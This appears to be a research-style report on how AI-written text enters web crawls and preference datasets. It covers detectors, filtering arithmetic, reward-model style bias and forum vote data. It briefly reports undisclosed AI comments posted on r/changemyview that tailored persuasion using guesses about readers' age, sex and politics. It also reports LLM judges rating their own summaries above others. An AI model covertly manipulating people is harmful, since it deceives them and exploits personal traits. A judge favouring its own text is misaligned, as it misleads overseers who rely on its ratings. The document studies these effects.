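Models train on words rather than pages, but none of these figures is a share of words. Weighting pages by length would raise Visokay and colleagues' estimate, because AI text appears on 30% of pages with 300 words or more and on 15–17% of shorter ones. But many pages with AI text also contain human sentences, and excluding those sentences from the AI share would lower the estimate. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a 2024 statement by OpenAI's chief executive that implies ChatGPT produced about a thousandth of humanity's daily words. That figure includes private replies that never reached a web page.

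### How detectors work and what their errors do

Pangram's detectors are classifiers trained on labelled examples of human and AI text. Binoculars, an older open detector, needs no labelled examples. It measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models, since AI text is usually more predictable than human text.

Visokay and colleagues calibrated the open version of Pangram to flag 1% of human text in a standard test set as AI-written. It flagged 4.5% of English web pages from 2019 to 2021, when almost nobody was publishing AI text, and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. It detected 72% of the AI texts in one English test set but only 36% in a set of texts in other languages.

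Researchers can correct an estimate for such errors. If a detector catches a share s of AI pages and wrongly flags a share e of human ones, and it flags a share f of all pages, the true AI share is

(f − e) / (s − e).

If a detector flags 22% of pages, and it correctly flags 90% of AI text and wrongly flags 5% of human text, the true share of AI text is 20%. If the detector now wrongly flags 10% of human text, the true share is only 15%. A rise in flagged pages can therefore come from more AI text or more false alarms, and researchers can measure false alarms on web pages only for the years before AI text was common.

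Visokay and colleagues assume that the detector error rates changed once, after 2021. Under that assumption, their estimate stays between 22.3% and 24.2% across a wide range of other assumptions. When they let the false-alarm rate drift continuously in a small pilot, the latest estimate ranged from 9% to 22%, so the stated 95% interval of 22.9–24.4% is too narrow to reflect the real uncertainty. The estimate also depends heavily on one detector, Pangram. Their second detector, Binoculars, offers little support because it did barely better than chance on real web pages and agreed with only 8–13% of Pangram's recent flags.

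Detector results for single pages are less reliable than totals. Pew compared Pangram's open and commercial versions on 62,370 pages, and the two agreed on 96% of them. Because both flag few pages, they would have agreed on about 90% by chance. If both flagged the same number of pages, each did not flag more than a third of the pages that the other flagged.

A developer who wants to remove AI text faces the same errors. Suppose the developer discards every page flagged by a detector that catches 90% of AI pages and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. From a pool of 50 AI and 50 human pages, 5 AI and 47.5 human pages remain on average, so about 10% of what is left is AI text. From a pool of 80 AI and 20 human pages, 8 AI and 19 human pages remain, or about 30% AI. The filter divides the ratio of AI to human pages by 9.5, so the more AI text the pool contains, the larger its share after filtering.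 The last column repeats the calculation with the error rates of the open Pangram detector in English.

| AI share of the pool | After filtering: 90% of AI caught, 5% of human pages lost | After filtering: 72% of AI caught, 4.5% of human pages lost |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 3% | 8% |
| 50% | 10% | 23% |
| 80% | 30% | 54% |
| 95% | 67% | 85% |

Detectors tend to miss the same texts, which limits the benefit of adding a second one. In the English test set, the open version of Pangram missed 28% of AI texts and the commercial version missed about 13%. Both versions missed the same 10% of AI texts, whereas the overlap would be less than 4% if their misses were independent.

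An average Common Crawl snapshot contains about 1.6 billion pages with enough text to score. If three quarters of them are human-written, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would also remove about 60 million human pages. Visokay and colleagues found that false alarms cluster on particular sites, probably because of their page templates, so these losses aren't random. Using the same detector every year would introduce another repeated bias by removing the same kinds of human writing each time.

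### Whether the web accumulates

Old pages stay in the crawls. If 10% of all pages in a snapshot are AI pages, and 35% of the new ones are, then about 70% of the snapshot must be from before ChatGPT. This assumes that Pew's dated pages are typical and that pages from before ChatGPT contain no AI text. The result supports the objection that Kazdan and colleagues raised to the replace loop.

A single snapshot is only part of the pool, however. The number of pages with enough text varied between 1.1 and 2.1 billion per snapshot from 2019 to 2026, while the archive grew to more than 300 billion pages, according to Axios. Training only on the latest snapshot is closer to the accumulate-subsample loop, while combining snapshots from every year is closer to plain accumulation and also keeps human versions of pages that their owners later rewrote with AI.

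The share of AI text in a training set also depends on how the developer removes duplicates. Suppose an archive has a million old human pages, each captured in ten snapshots, and a million new AI pages, each captured in two. If the developer keeps every capture, 17% of the data are AI pages. If the developer keeps one copy of each page, half are. FineWeb, an open training corpus made from 96 Common Crawl snapshots, was stripped of near-duplicates within each snapshot but not between snapshots, because models trained on the result did better. This gives long-lived pages extra weight. Duplicate filters are also better at removing copied human text than AI articles that make the same points in different words.

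Quality filters could raise or lower the share of AI text. Favoring well-known sites would lower it, because Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 12% of pages from the most heavily linked sites and on 27.5% of pages from the least linked ones. The rate was about 6% on .edu and .gov sites and 29.5% on .com sites. Favoring long pages would raise the share.

Search engines also select pages, and the evidence on whether they favor AI text is mixed. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, took ten web pages for each of 1,000 queries and added AI articles written to rank well. When half the pool was AI, AI articles took 68% of the top-ten places under a standard keyword ranking and 76% when a language model did the ranking. The AI articles were also correct more often than the web pages, 67% against 52%, so the ranking may partly have rewarded better answers.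 When the AI articles were deliberately misleading, the language model kept nearly all of them out. By contrast, in Ahrefs' *Google Doesn’t Punish AI Content; It Punishes Bad Content (331k Pages Studied)*, Google had indexed 49% of pages with little AI text and 40% of those with the most. In an even mix of the two groups, indexing at those rates would lower the AI-heavy share only from 50% to 45%. Training filters use other criteria, so neither result shows how they affect the share of AI text.

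Favoring recent pages has a clearer effect on the AI share. By Pew's figures, keeping only pages from after ChatGPT's release would raise it from 10% to about 35%.

Training sets have grown quickly, but they still use only a small part of the available text. Schaeffer and colleagues note that Meta trained Llama 1 on 1.4 trillion tokens, Llama 2 on 2 trillion and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, out of an estimated quadrillion available. Plain accumulation requires training on all the available text, which no developer does. But developers' training sets do grow, whereas the experiments with a constant training budget kept the sample size fixed. If a training set grows tenfold while its human share falls from 100% to 75%, it contains 7.5 times as much human text as before. Schaeffer and colleagues expect the supply of training text to run out eventually, which would end this growth.

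New human text also keeps arriving. If 35% of new pages contain AI text, the remaining 65% give a rough estimate of the share of new data that is fresh and real. At that share, the drift from a repeated bias b in the regression loop would level off at about 0.5b, compared with 4b if only a fifth of new data were fresh and real. The true share could be lower than 65%, because detectors miss some AI pages, or higher, because many AI-edited pages still contain new information from people. It is also falling. Common Crawl misses some new human writing because it can't collect pages behind logins, inside apps or on sites that block crawlers.

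AI text on the web seems to have a consistent bias. Dolezal and colleagues tested six common beliefs about the effects of AI text, and The Decoder reports that the data supported two: the web is becoming narrower in meaning and more positive in tone.

### Testing a whole corpus for contamination

Developers can estimate how much AI text a corpus contains from changes in word frequencies, without judging every page. Weixin Liang and colleagues have used this approach to estimate the share of AI-modified text in scientific papers. These signals change as models change. Bestvater and colleagues found that em dashes on pages published since ChatGPT's release rose from 5.8 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 11.2 in early 2026. Words typical of AI, such as "delve" and "tapestry", peaked at 28 per 10,000 in late 2025 and then fell to 26, even though the share of pages flagged as AI kept rising.

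*SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) combines three statistics: the variety of words, how quickly the frequencies of rare phrases fall off, and how much a text's predictability differs between three small language models. It uses them to measure how far a corpus is from a reference sample written before AI text was common, accounting for how the three normally vary together. The method needs no access to the model that wrote the AI text, and errors on single documents can average out.

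The tests so far are very small. In 36 artificial corpora of 20 documents each, the combined score had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the true share of contamination. Word variety alone reached 0.97, probably because the contamination consisted of repetitive handwritten templates. Fluent AI text would be harder to detect this way. A simple threshold meant to give 5% false alarms gave 21% on clean legal, clinical and encyclopedic text, most likely because it relied on only 15 documents. Setting the threshold with a separate sample of 100 reduced false alarms to between 4% and 7%, though most of the "clean" text in this test also came from templates.

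Myakala and colleagues also tried removing the most suspicious parts of a corpus before training a small model on eight invented facts. The contamination hadn't harmed the model's recall, so the test couldn't show a benefit from removing it. Removing three quarters of the corpus deleted some of the documents that contained the facts, and recall fell. The full method took at least 3,700 processor-hours per billion tokens, or more than 50 million hours for a corpus the size of Llama 3's. Graphics processors would reduce this considerably, but the team didn't measure by how much.

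### Watermarks, provenance records and old archives

A watermark is a hidden pattern that a developer builds into a model's output. In one well-known design, the model uses a secret rule to split its vocabulary into two halves before each token, and favours one half. Ordinary text of 200 tokens would contain about 100 from the favoured halves, give or take 7, so a text with 150 is almost certainly watermarked. The false-alarm rate can be calculated from the design, whereas a classifier's has to be measured on each kind of human text.

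A watermark identifies only text from models whose developers use one and share a way to check for it. People who run an open model themselves can leave the watermark out, and rewriting a text weakens it. Watermarks also can't identify older AI text generated without them. A missing watermark therefore doesn't show that a person wrote the text.

Provenance records list who published a text, when, and with which tools. They can help a developer find publishers who vouch for human authorship, or date a page by when a crawler first captured it rather than by the printed date, which the page's owner can change. But the records depend on honest reporting, and they are lost when someone copies the text to another page.

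Archives from before late 2022 provide the most reliable supply of human text. When Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram's commercial detector on 20,100 pages captured before 2022, it flagged only two. Only a little text from earlier models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3 was online by then. Common Crawl's archive goes back to 2008 and is open to anyone, and Schaeffer and colleagues say that the leading AI companies have already collected such data. These archives meet the condition of keeping the original real data, and researchers can use them to measure how often detectors flag human text by mistake. But they contain nothing about later events, software or slang, so they can't replace fresh real data.

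## How preference data are mined from the web and where model output enters them

A model can write either text in a preference pair or supply the label, so a site's share of AI text is only a starting point for estimating how contaminated its pairs are. Contamination also depends on how developers turn pages into pairs.

### Votes and accepted answers

A year before ChatGPT came out, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, trained reward models on millions of cheap preference pairs mined from the web, then fine-tuned the models on small sets of expensive pairs. Most of the web pairs, 5.8 million, came from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow. Each answer scored log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to a whole number, plus 1 if the person who asked the question had accepted it. Two answers to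 the same question made a pair if their scores differed.

For *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) collected about 15 million preference pairs from the same network. They scored each answer by subtracting downvotes from upvotes, counting acceptance as one extra upvote. In one pair, someone asks whether a planet that orbits a single star could have gravity. The preferred answer, which has 4 upvotes, briefly explains that everything with mass has gravity. The other is long, drifts into tidal locking, and has no upvotes.

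The choice of scoring rule can change which answer is labeled as preferred. If an accepted answer has 5 upvotes and a rival has 7, with no downvotes, the accepted answer wins 4 to 3 under the 2021 rule but loses 6 to 7 under the 2025 rule.

On Reddit, early comments tend to score higher because more people see them. The Stanford Human Preferences Dataset (SHP, 2023) corrects for this by using a pair of comments only if the higher-scoring one was not posted earlier. In an example from the cooking section, someone wants to break raspberries down to the seeds. One reply suggests an enzyme that breaks down cellulose, and another describes how raspberry stains fade from a dress. SHP labels the later reply as preferred if it scores higher, but drops the pair if the earlier reply scores higher, because that lead could come from exposure alone.

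SHP has about 385,000 pairs from 18 subreddits (Reddit's topic forums). The posts date from before 2023, so at most a month of them are from after ChatGPT's release. The dataset includes only posts with a score of at least 10 and comments with a score of at least 2, and it excludes edited posts and comments by moderators, deleted users or the post's author. Its successor, Stanford NLP's *SHP-2* (2023), adds Stack Exchange and has about 4.8 million pairs.

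### Edits and model-written alternatives

Wikipedia keeps every version of every page, and editors often explain their changes. When an editor undoes "suspected vandalism", the damaged and restored versions of the section form a pair, with the restored one preferred. For example, if someone changes the length of a river from 300 kilometres to 3 and an editor changes it back, the version with 300 is preferred. Askell and colleagues made 1.4 million pairs this way. These labels are more reliable than votes because someone decided that a specific change was bad, but a model trained on them mostly learns to recognise crude damage. Wikipedia also has bots that undo vandalism, so some of the labels may already have come from programs.

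A developer can also make preference pairs without recorded choices by assuming that human text is better than a model's. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, start with prompts and reference responses. The current model writes a response to each prompt, the reference counts as preferred, and the next model trains on these pairs. In their example, the prompt is a question about how most commuters in Southampton travel. The model's response contains invented exact percentages, while the reference response is that buses have historically been the most popular.

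| Collection | Pairs | Which text counts as better | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Askell and colleagues, Stack Exchange | 5.8 million | Higher score from upvotes and acceptance | Published in 2021 |
| Askell and colleagues, Reddit | 1.1 million | Comment with more upvotes | Published in 2021 |
| Askell and colleagues, Wikipedia | 1.4 million | Version restored after suspected vandalism | Published in 2021 |
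| Stanford, SHP | 385,000 | Later comment with the higher score | Posts from before 2023 |
| Stanford NLP, SHP-2 | 4.8 million | Reply with the higher score, allowing for timing | Uploaded in July 2023 |
| Wang and colleagues | 15 million | More net votes, with acceptance as one vote | Published in 2025, no cut-off given |
| Chen and colleagues | 50,000–100,000 per round | Reference text over the model's own | Published in 2024 |

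SHP's early cut-off date excludes nearly all chatbot answers. Wang and colleagues published more than two years after ChatGPT's release, but they describe neither a cut-off date nor a filter for AI text.

Some newer reward models use data other than forum votes. *RightDiff* (2026) draws on about 109,000 pairs from public collections, including pairs labelled by professional annotators and pairs of working and deliberately broken programs. Data that avoid forum votes may still include model output, since *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) describes preference data in general as noisy and "often based on LLM judges".

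### How many pairs contain AI text

Suppose 30% of the answers on a forum are AI-written, and a developer pairs answers at random. If the two answers in a pair are independent, both are human-written with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, and both are AI-written with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. The remaining 42% of pairs have one of each.

| AI share of answers | Both human | Mixed | Both AI |
|---|---|---|---|
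| 2.5% | 95% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| 30% | 49% | 42% | 9% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 80% | 4% | 32% | 64% |

When the AI share is small, the share of pairs with some AI text is nearly twice as large.

Real answers aren't independent, because some questions attract more AI answers than others. If half the questions have no AI answers and 60% of the answers to the other half are AI-written, the overall share is still 30%, but 58% of pairs are purely human, 24% are mixed and 18% are purely AI-written. A developer who knows only the overall share can't work out the number of mixed pairs.

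### Why mixed pairs matter most

Chatbot answers tend to have a recognisable style, and a reward model can learn to reward or penalise it. Suppose the style changes an answer's reward by an amount s. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two answers' rewards, so s cancels if both answers have the style and doesn't appear if neither does. Only pairs in which exactly one answer has the style therefore provide information about s.

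If AI answers win 60% of mixed pairs against human answers of equal quality, the fitted bonus for machine style is s = log(60/40), or about 0.41. Repeatedly choosing among many outputs with this bonus would multiply the odds of the machine style by 1.5 in every round. If AI answers win 40% of the time, s is −0.41 and the reward model penalises the style.

The size of the bonus doesn't depend on the number of mixed pairs, though having fewer makes the estimate less precise. If 1% of answers were AI-written, about 2% of pairs would be mixed. In a collection of 15 million pairs, that is 300,000, enough to estimate s to within about 0.01. Removing most of the AI text from a large collection therefore doesn't remove most of the bias, as long as the reward model can recognise the style. A reward model that can't recognise it may instead attach the preference to length or formatting, which also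 affects how it scores human answers.

In practice the two answers also differ in quality. If AI answers win because they are more accurate, the bonus partly rewards accuracy, and the labels alone aren't enough to distinguish this from a reward for style.

An experiment by Askell and colleagues suggests that reward models learn to distinguish human text from model text. In each of their Reddit pairs, they kept the better human comment and replaced the worse one with text from a language model. Pretraining on these pairs helped more than pretraining on purely human pairs on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test whose wrong answers are all model-written. It also helped somewhat more than the human pairs did on a summarisation task that included many model-written summaries. On ethics questions with no model-written text, the results were mixed. The researchers suspected that the advantage came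 from the model-written text in the tests.

They avoided the problem in their work on computer programs by using a model to write both the correct and the incorrect version in every pair. The broken programs used in *RightDiff* were similarly stripped of giveaways, such as comments that mention the error. Forum data don't allow this control because the developer doesn't choose who writes the answers.

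### AI answers on question-and-answer sites

Stack Overflow bans AI-generated answers, but *SOGPTSpotter* (2026), which presents a detector built for the site, reports that they still increased significantly. The paper also reports that moderators used the detector to find and remove suspected AI answers. A ban reduces the number of AI answers, but those that remain are likely to be the ones that look most human.

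Estimates for other sites differ widely. *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024) found that the AI share on the blogging site Medium rose from 10% to 30% between December 2022 and July 2023. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, cite supervised detectors' estimates of roughly 40% on Medium and Quora but only about 2.5% on Reddit. If answers were paired at random, 48% of pairs would contain one human and one AI answer at a 40% share, compared with 5% at Reddit's share.

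La Cava and colleagues ran their own detector on 9 million long Reddit comments from 2022 to 2024. Even though they set it to flag only near-certain cases, the share of comments flagged as AI-generated reached 6.3% in r/askscience in July 2023. That subreddit is one of SHP's sources, although SHP's data end before then. A slightly looser threshold doubled the estimated prevalence.

They also compared votes on AI and human comments from the same subreddit and month. 76 of the 102 comparisons showed no consistent difference. AI comments scored higher in 25 of the other 26. Ten of those cases were in r/relationship_advice, where a random AI comment would beat a random human one about 64% of the time, counting ties as half, which corresponds to a bonus of about 0.58.

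This is the closest measurement of s on a real forum, but the comparison didn't match comments by post or topic, and AI comments were longer on average. Seven of the 26 cases came from r/teenagers, some from before ChatGPT existed. Much of the flagged text there was repetitive and lacked punctuation, so the detector may have picked up spam rather than chatbot answers.

An experiment on r/changemyview, where users reward comments that change their minds, found a much stronger preference for AI-written comments. In April 2025 the subreddit's moderators revealed that University of Zurich researchers had posted more than a thousand such comments there without telling users. The researchers' draft reported that these comments changed minds three to six times as often as human ones. Some used guesses about the reader's age, sex and politics, so they weren't typical chatbot answers. But r/changemyview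 is the fourth-largest source of pairs in SHP, and a new collection from it could contain comments like these.

### The fall in human posting

The supply of human answers has also fallen. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) found that weekly posts on Stack Overflow fell from about 60,000 to 40,000 within six months of ChatGPT's release. The estimated fall relative to similar sites was 15.6%, or 25% in a later version of the study. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) counted 22% fewer answers after the release, and 26% fewer questions with an accepted answer.

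Preference pairs can disappear faster than answers because each pair needs two answers. If each answer independently had a 22% chance of disappearing, 0.78 × 0.78 = 61% of pairs would survive. If 22% of questions disappeared at random with all their answers, about 78% of pairs would survive. Wang and colleagues found that most Stack Exchange questions already had only one answer and so yielded no pairs.

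*The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) tracked Stack Overflow questions from 2020 to 2025 and found the decline concentrated in easier topics with plenty of existing data. New preference pairs from the site therefore increasingly concern hard or unusual problems, while people take routine questions to chatbots and leave no public vote.

Reddit doesn't show the same decline. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, compared 26 advice communities with 90 hobby communities over the same months. Posts to the advice communities rose by an estimated 5.1%, and the data rule out a fall of more than 3.4%. They also repeated the analysis for 66 dates before ChatGPT existed and often got effects as large as those in earlier studies. Some of the effects reported in those studies may therefore reflect an older trend rather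 than ChatGPT. This is a good reason to doubt the exact size of the Stack Overflow estimates, but a drop of a third in six months is hard to attribute to a gradual trend.

Comments on Reddit may have increased after Google began showing AI summaries above its search results. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) found that the numbers of comments and commenters then rose in ordinary subreddits, but not in those with adult content.

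Models may write some comments even where the number of comments holds steady. Ibrahim and Zaki estimate that AI-written posts rose by 2 to 3 percentage points more in advice communities than in hobby communities, but found no such difference for comments. Comments matter more than posts for preference data, but the detectors worked poorly on them. In a test on replies from four chatbots, the better of the two detectors reliably identified replies from only two of the chatbots, and the other did barely better than guessing on replies from the newest. Comparing communities also can't measure an increase that affected both kinds equally.

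### What a vote measures

A vote records that someone liked an answer, and the reason could be its accuracy, its tone or a joke. SHP's makers warn that the preferred comment isn't necessarily the more factual one, and that Reddit users are disproportionately male and from rich English-speaking countries. Scores are also public, and people are more likely to upvote a comment that already has a high score, so a small early lead can grow without any new judgment of quality.

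Long answers have an advantage too. Wang and colleagues found a weak positive correlation between length and upvotes on Stack Exchange. Early in training, their reward models correctly ranked 82% of pairs in which the longer answer was preferred, but only 57% of those in which the shorter one was. More data and larger models reduced this reliance on length. In the information-seeking subreddits that La Cava and colleagues studied, long comments flagged as AI averaged 335 words, compared with 264 for human ones. A reward model that scores longer comments higher would therefore favour AI comments even if it had never learned to recognise their style.

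The order in which answers are posted can bias preference labels for or against AI text. Suppose AI answers are as good as human ones but always appear first, because a chatbot takes seconds to write one. If developers compare raw vote totals, the extra exposure makes AI answers win more than half of the pairs that contain one AI and one human answer. SHP keeps a pair only if the preferred comment was not posted earlier than the other, so AI answers would lose every such pair that remained. From the same votes, a reward model would learn to score machine style higher under the first method and lower under the second.

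Vote totals also exaggerate slight preferences among voters. Suppose 20% of voters ask a chatbot which of two answers is right and vote for its pick, which is the AI-written answer 80% of the time. The other voters have no preference. Each vote goes to the AI answer with probability 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 56%. With nine independent voters, the AI answer gets the most votes about 64% of the time, and with 101 voters about 89%. The pair records only which answer won, so a 56% preference among individuals looks much stronger in the labels. Most Stack Exchange answers get fewer than ten upvotes, which limits the effect, but herding would increase it.

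A forum page doesn't show how a voter reached a decision, so the 20% in this example is only an illustration. A voter who consults a chatbot is most likely to be misled when the same chatbot wrote one of the answers, because it may repeat its own mistake. Voters can also be misled without consulting one. *Do LLMs Consider Security?* (2025) describes earlier work in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 Stack Overflow questions contained incorrect information, and adds that many developers still prefer ChatGPT because its answers are well worded.

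### Judges that filter or relabel pairs

Developers who distrust votes often use a model to check them. Wang and colleagues used an existing reward model to remove every pair in which the losing answer scored higher. With pairs from Quora, this filter raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, from 69% to 85%. With pairs from Stack Exchange, accuracy barely changed, from 84.4% to 84.9%.

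Wang and colleagues then trained models only on the pairs the filter would have removed. These models scored between 16% and 20% on RewardBench, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Reversing their choices would have given 80% to 84%, close to the scores of models trained on the pairs the filter kept. They conclude that filtering trains a model to reproduce the filter's preferences, and that developers should treat the removed votes as genuine preferences rather than noise.

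The first conclusion is sound, but the second doesn't follow. Every removed pair has a label that contradicts the filter, so a model trained on those pairs will learn the reverse of the filter's judgments whether the votes were right or wrong. The experiment shows how completely a filter can override the votes, but not whether the filter or the votes were more accurate.

The filter keeps a pair only if the voters and the judge agree, so a judge that favours machine text biases the labels in the same direction. Suppose voters have no preference in mixed pairs, but the judge picks the AI answer 70% of the time. Both pick the AI answer in 0.5 × 0.7 = 35% of mixed pairs and the human answer in 0.5 × 0.3 = 15%, so AI answers win 70% of the pairs that remain. If voters already favour AI answers by 60 to 40, the figure rises to 78%. The bias is hard to notice because every label in the filtered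 set still agrees with a human vote.

Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng reported in 2024 that language models such as GPT-4 can rate their own summaries above others that people consider equally good. When they trained models to recognise their own writing better, the bias grew stronger. A judge can also favour other models' text for simpler reasons, such as its length. Wang and colleagues found that correcting for length and formatting made a large difference when GPT-4 or members of the public had chosen the better response, but little when trained experts had.

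### Readers whose taste has shifted

Someone who reads chatbot answers every day may come to expect headings, a polite opening and a summary, and then vote for human answers that have them. A developer couldn't avoid this effect by removing AI text, because it would change the labels even on pairs in which people wrote both answers.

The evidence that AI text changes what readers prefer is weak. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* found no significant change in how much people typically appreciated Stack Overflow posts in the months after ChatGPT's release, but average votes can stay the same while voters change what they reward. La Cava and colleagues point to research suggesting that AI tools influence how people write, but this doesn't show that the tools change what people like to read. A direct test would be to show new readers pairs of posts from before 2022,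 with the scores hidden, and compare their choices with the original votes. If the test were repeated every few years with the same pairs, any change in the results would come from the readers.

Ferbach and colleagues and their successors simulated the users in their experiments on repeated choosing, so the experiments don't measure what happens when real forum votes train a chatbot and its answers return to the same forum.

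### When the "human" text comes from a model

A person's vote for an answer still reflects that person's choice, even if an AI wrote the answer. But when developers assume that human text is better and label it that way, the label depends entirely on where the text came from, so it can be wrong if a chatbot wrote the supposedly human text.

This had already happened in the work of Chen and colleagues, who describe the preferred responses as human but took them from UltraChat200k, a selection from about 1.4 million dialogues that OpenAI's models produced. In the Southampton example, the reference response opens with a common chatbot disclaimer about not having access to current data.

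Their method still worked. Over four rounds, the model's average score on a set of six standard tests rose from 58.1 to 63.2. The theory explains why the origin of the text made no difference to the training. If p(y) is the current model's probability of a response y and q(y) is its probability in the reference data, the ideal next model gives y a probability proportional to

p(y) × (q(y) / p(y))^(1/λ),

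where λ limits the size of each step. With λ = 2, a response that is 16 times as common in the reference data as in the model's output is about 4 times as common after one round and twice as common after two, apart from a common factor. Training stops changing the model only when it matches the reference data, whoever wrote them. Chen and colleagues were in effect teaching a small model to imitate a stronger one.

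A developer can't assume that the hidden author of a web text is stronger than the model being trained. If a model just like that one wrote the reference text, the two responses in each pair are interchangeable and the label is random. Text from an older, weaker chatbot would do more harm, because the labels would teach the new model to prefer worse answers.

Suppose an old chatbot wrote 30% of the answers presumed to be human. Suppose also that readers prefer the chatbot's answers to the new model's 20% of the time, and the human answers to the new model's 60% of the time. The share of labels that match readers' preferences is then 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 48%, slightly worse than guessing. Without the old chatbot's text, it would be 60%.

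Labels that always mark the reference text as better than the model's answer become less accurate as the model improves, even if all the reference text is human. Once readers prefer the model's answers more than half the time, most of the labels are wrong. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed human target limits how well the model can perform.

### Independent checks on a vote

A useful check on a vote has to rely on something other than what influenced it. A developer can run the code in a programming answer, and an expert can look up a factual claim without seeing the score. The asker's acceptance of an answer is partly independent, because the asker may have tried the solution but can also see the votes. More votes on the same page add less evidence than they seem to, since later voters see the earlier total. A chatbot's opinion isn't independent if chatbots wrote some of the answers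 or advised some of the voters.

People who can't see vote counts can also judge answers wrongly. Wang and colleagues give an example from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbot answers, in which someone preferred a false mathematical proof to a correct refutation. Their reward model, trained on forum votes, ranked the two correctly. Blind choices therefore help check for the effects of popularity and timing, but correctness needs a separate test.

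For questions of taste, the best available check is to show new readers the same two answers in random order, without scores, dates or names, and ask them to choose one. With 1,000 pairs, a developer could estimate how often readers agree with the votes to within about 3 percentage points. Comparing recent pairs with pairs from before 2022 would show whether agreement has fallen. To tell whether AI text caused any drop, the developer would also need to know which pairs mix human and AI text, and current detectors are least reliable on short comments.
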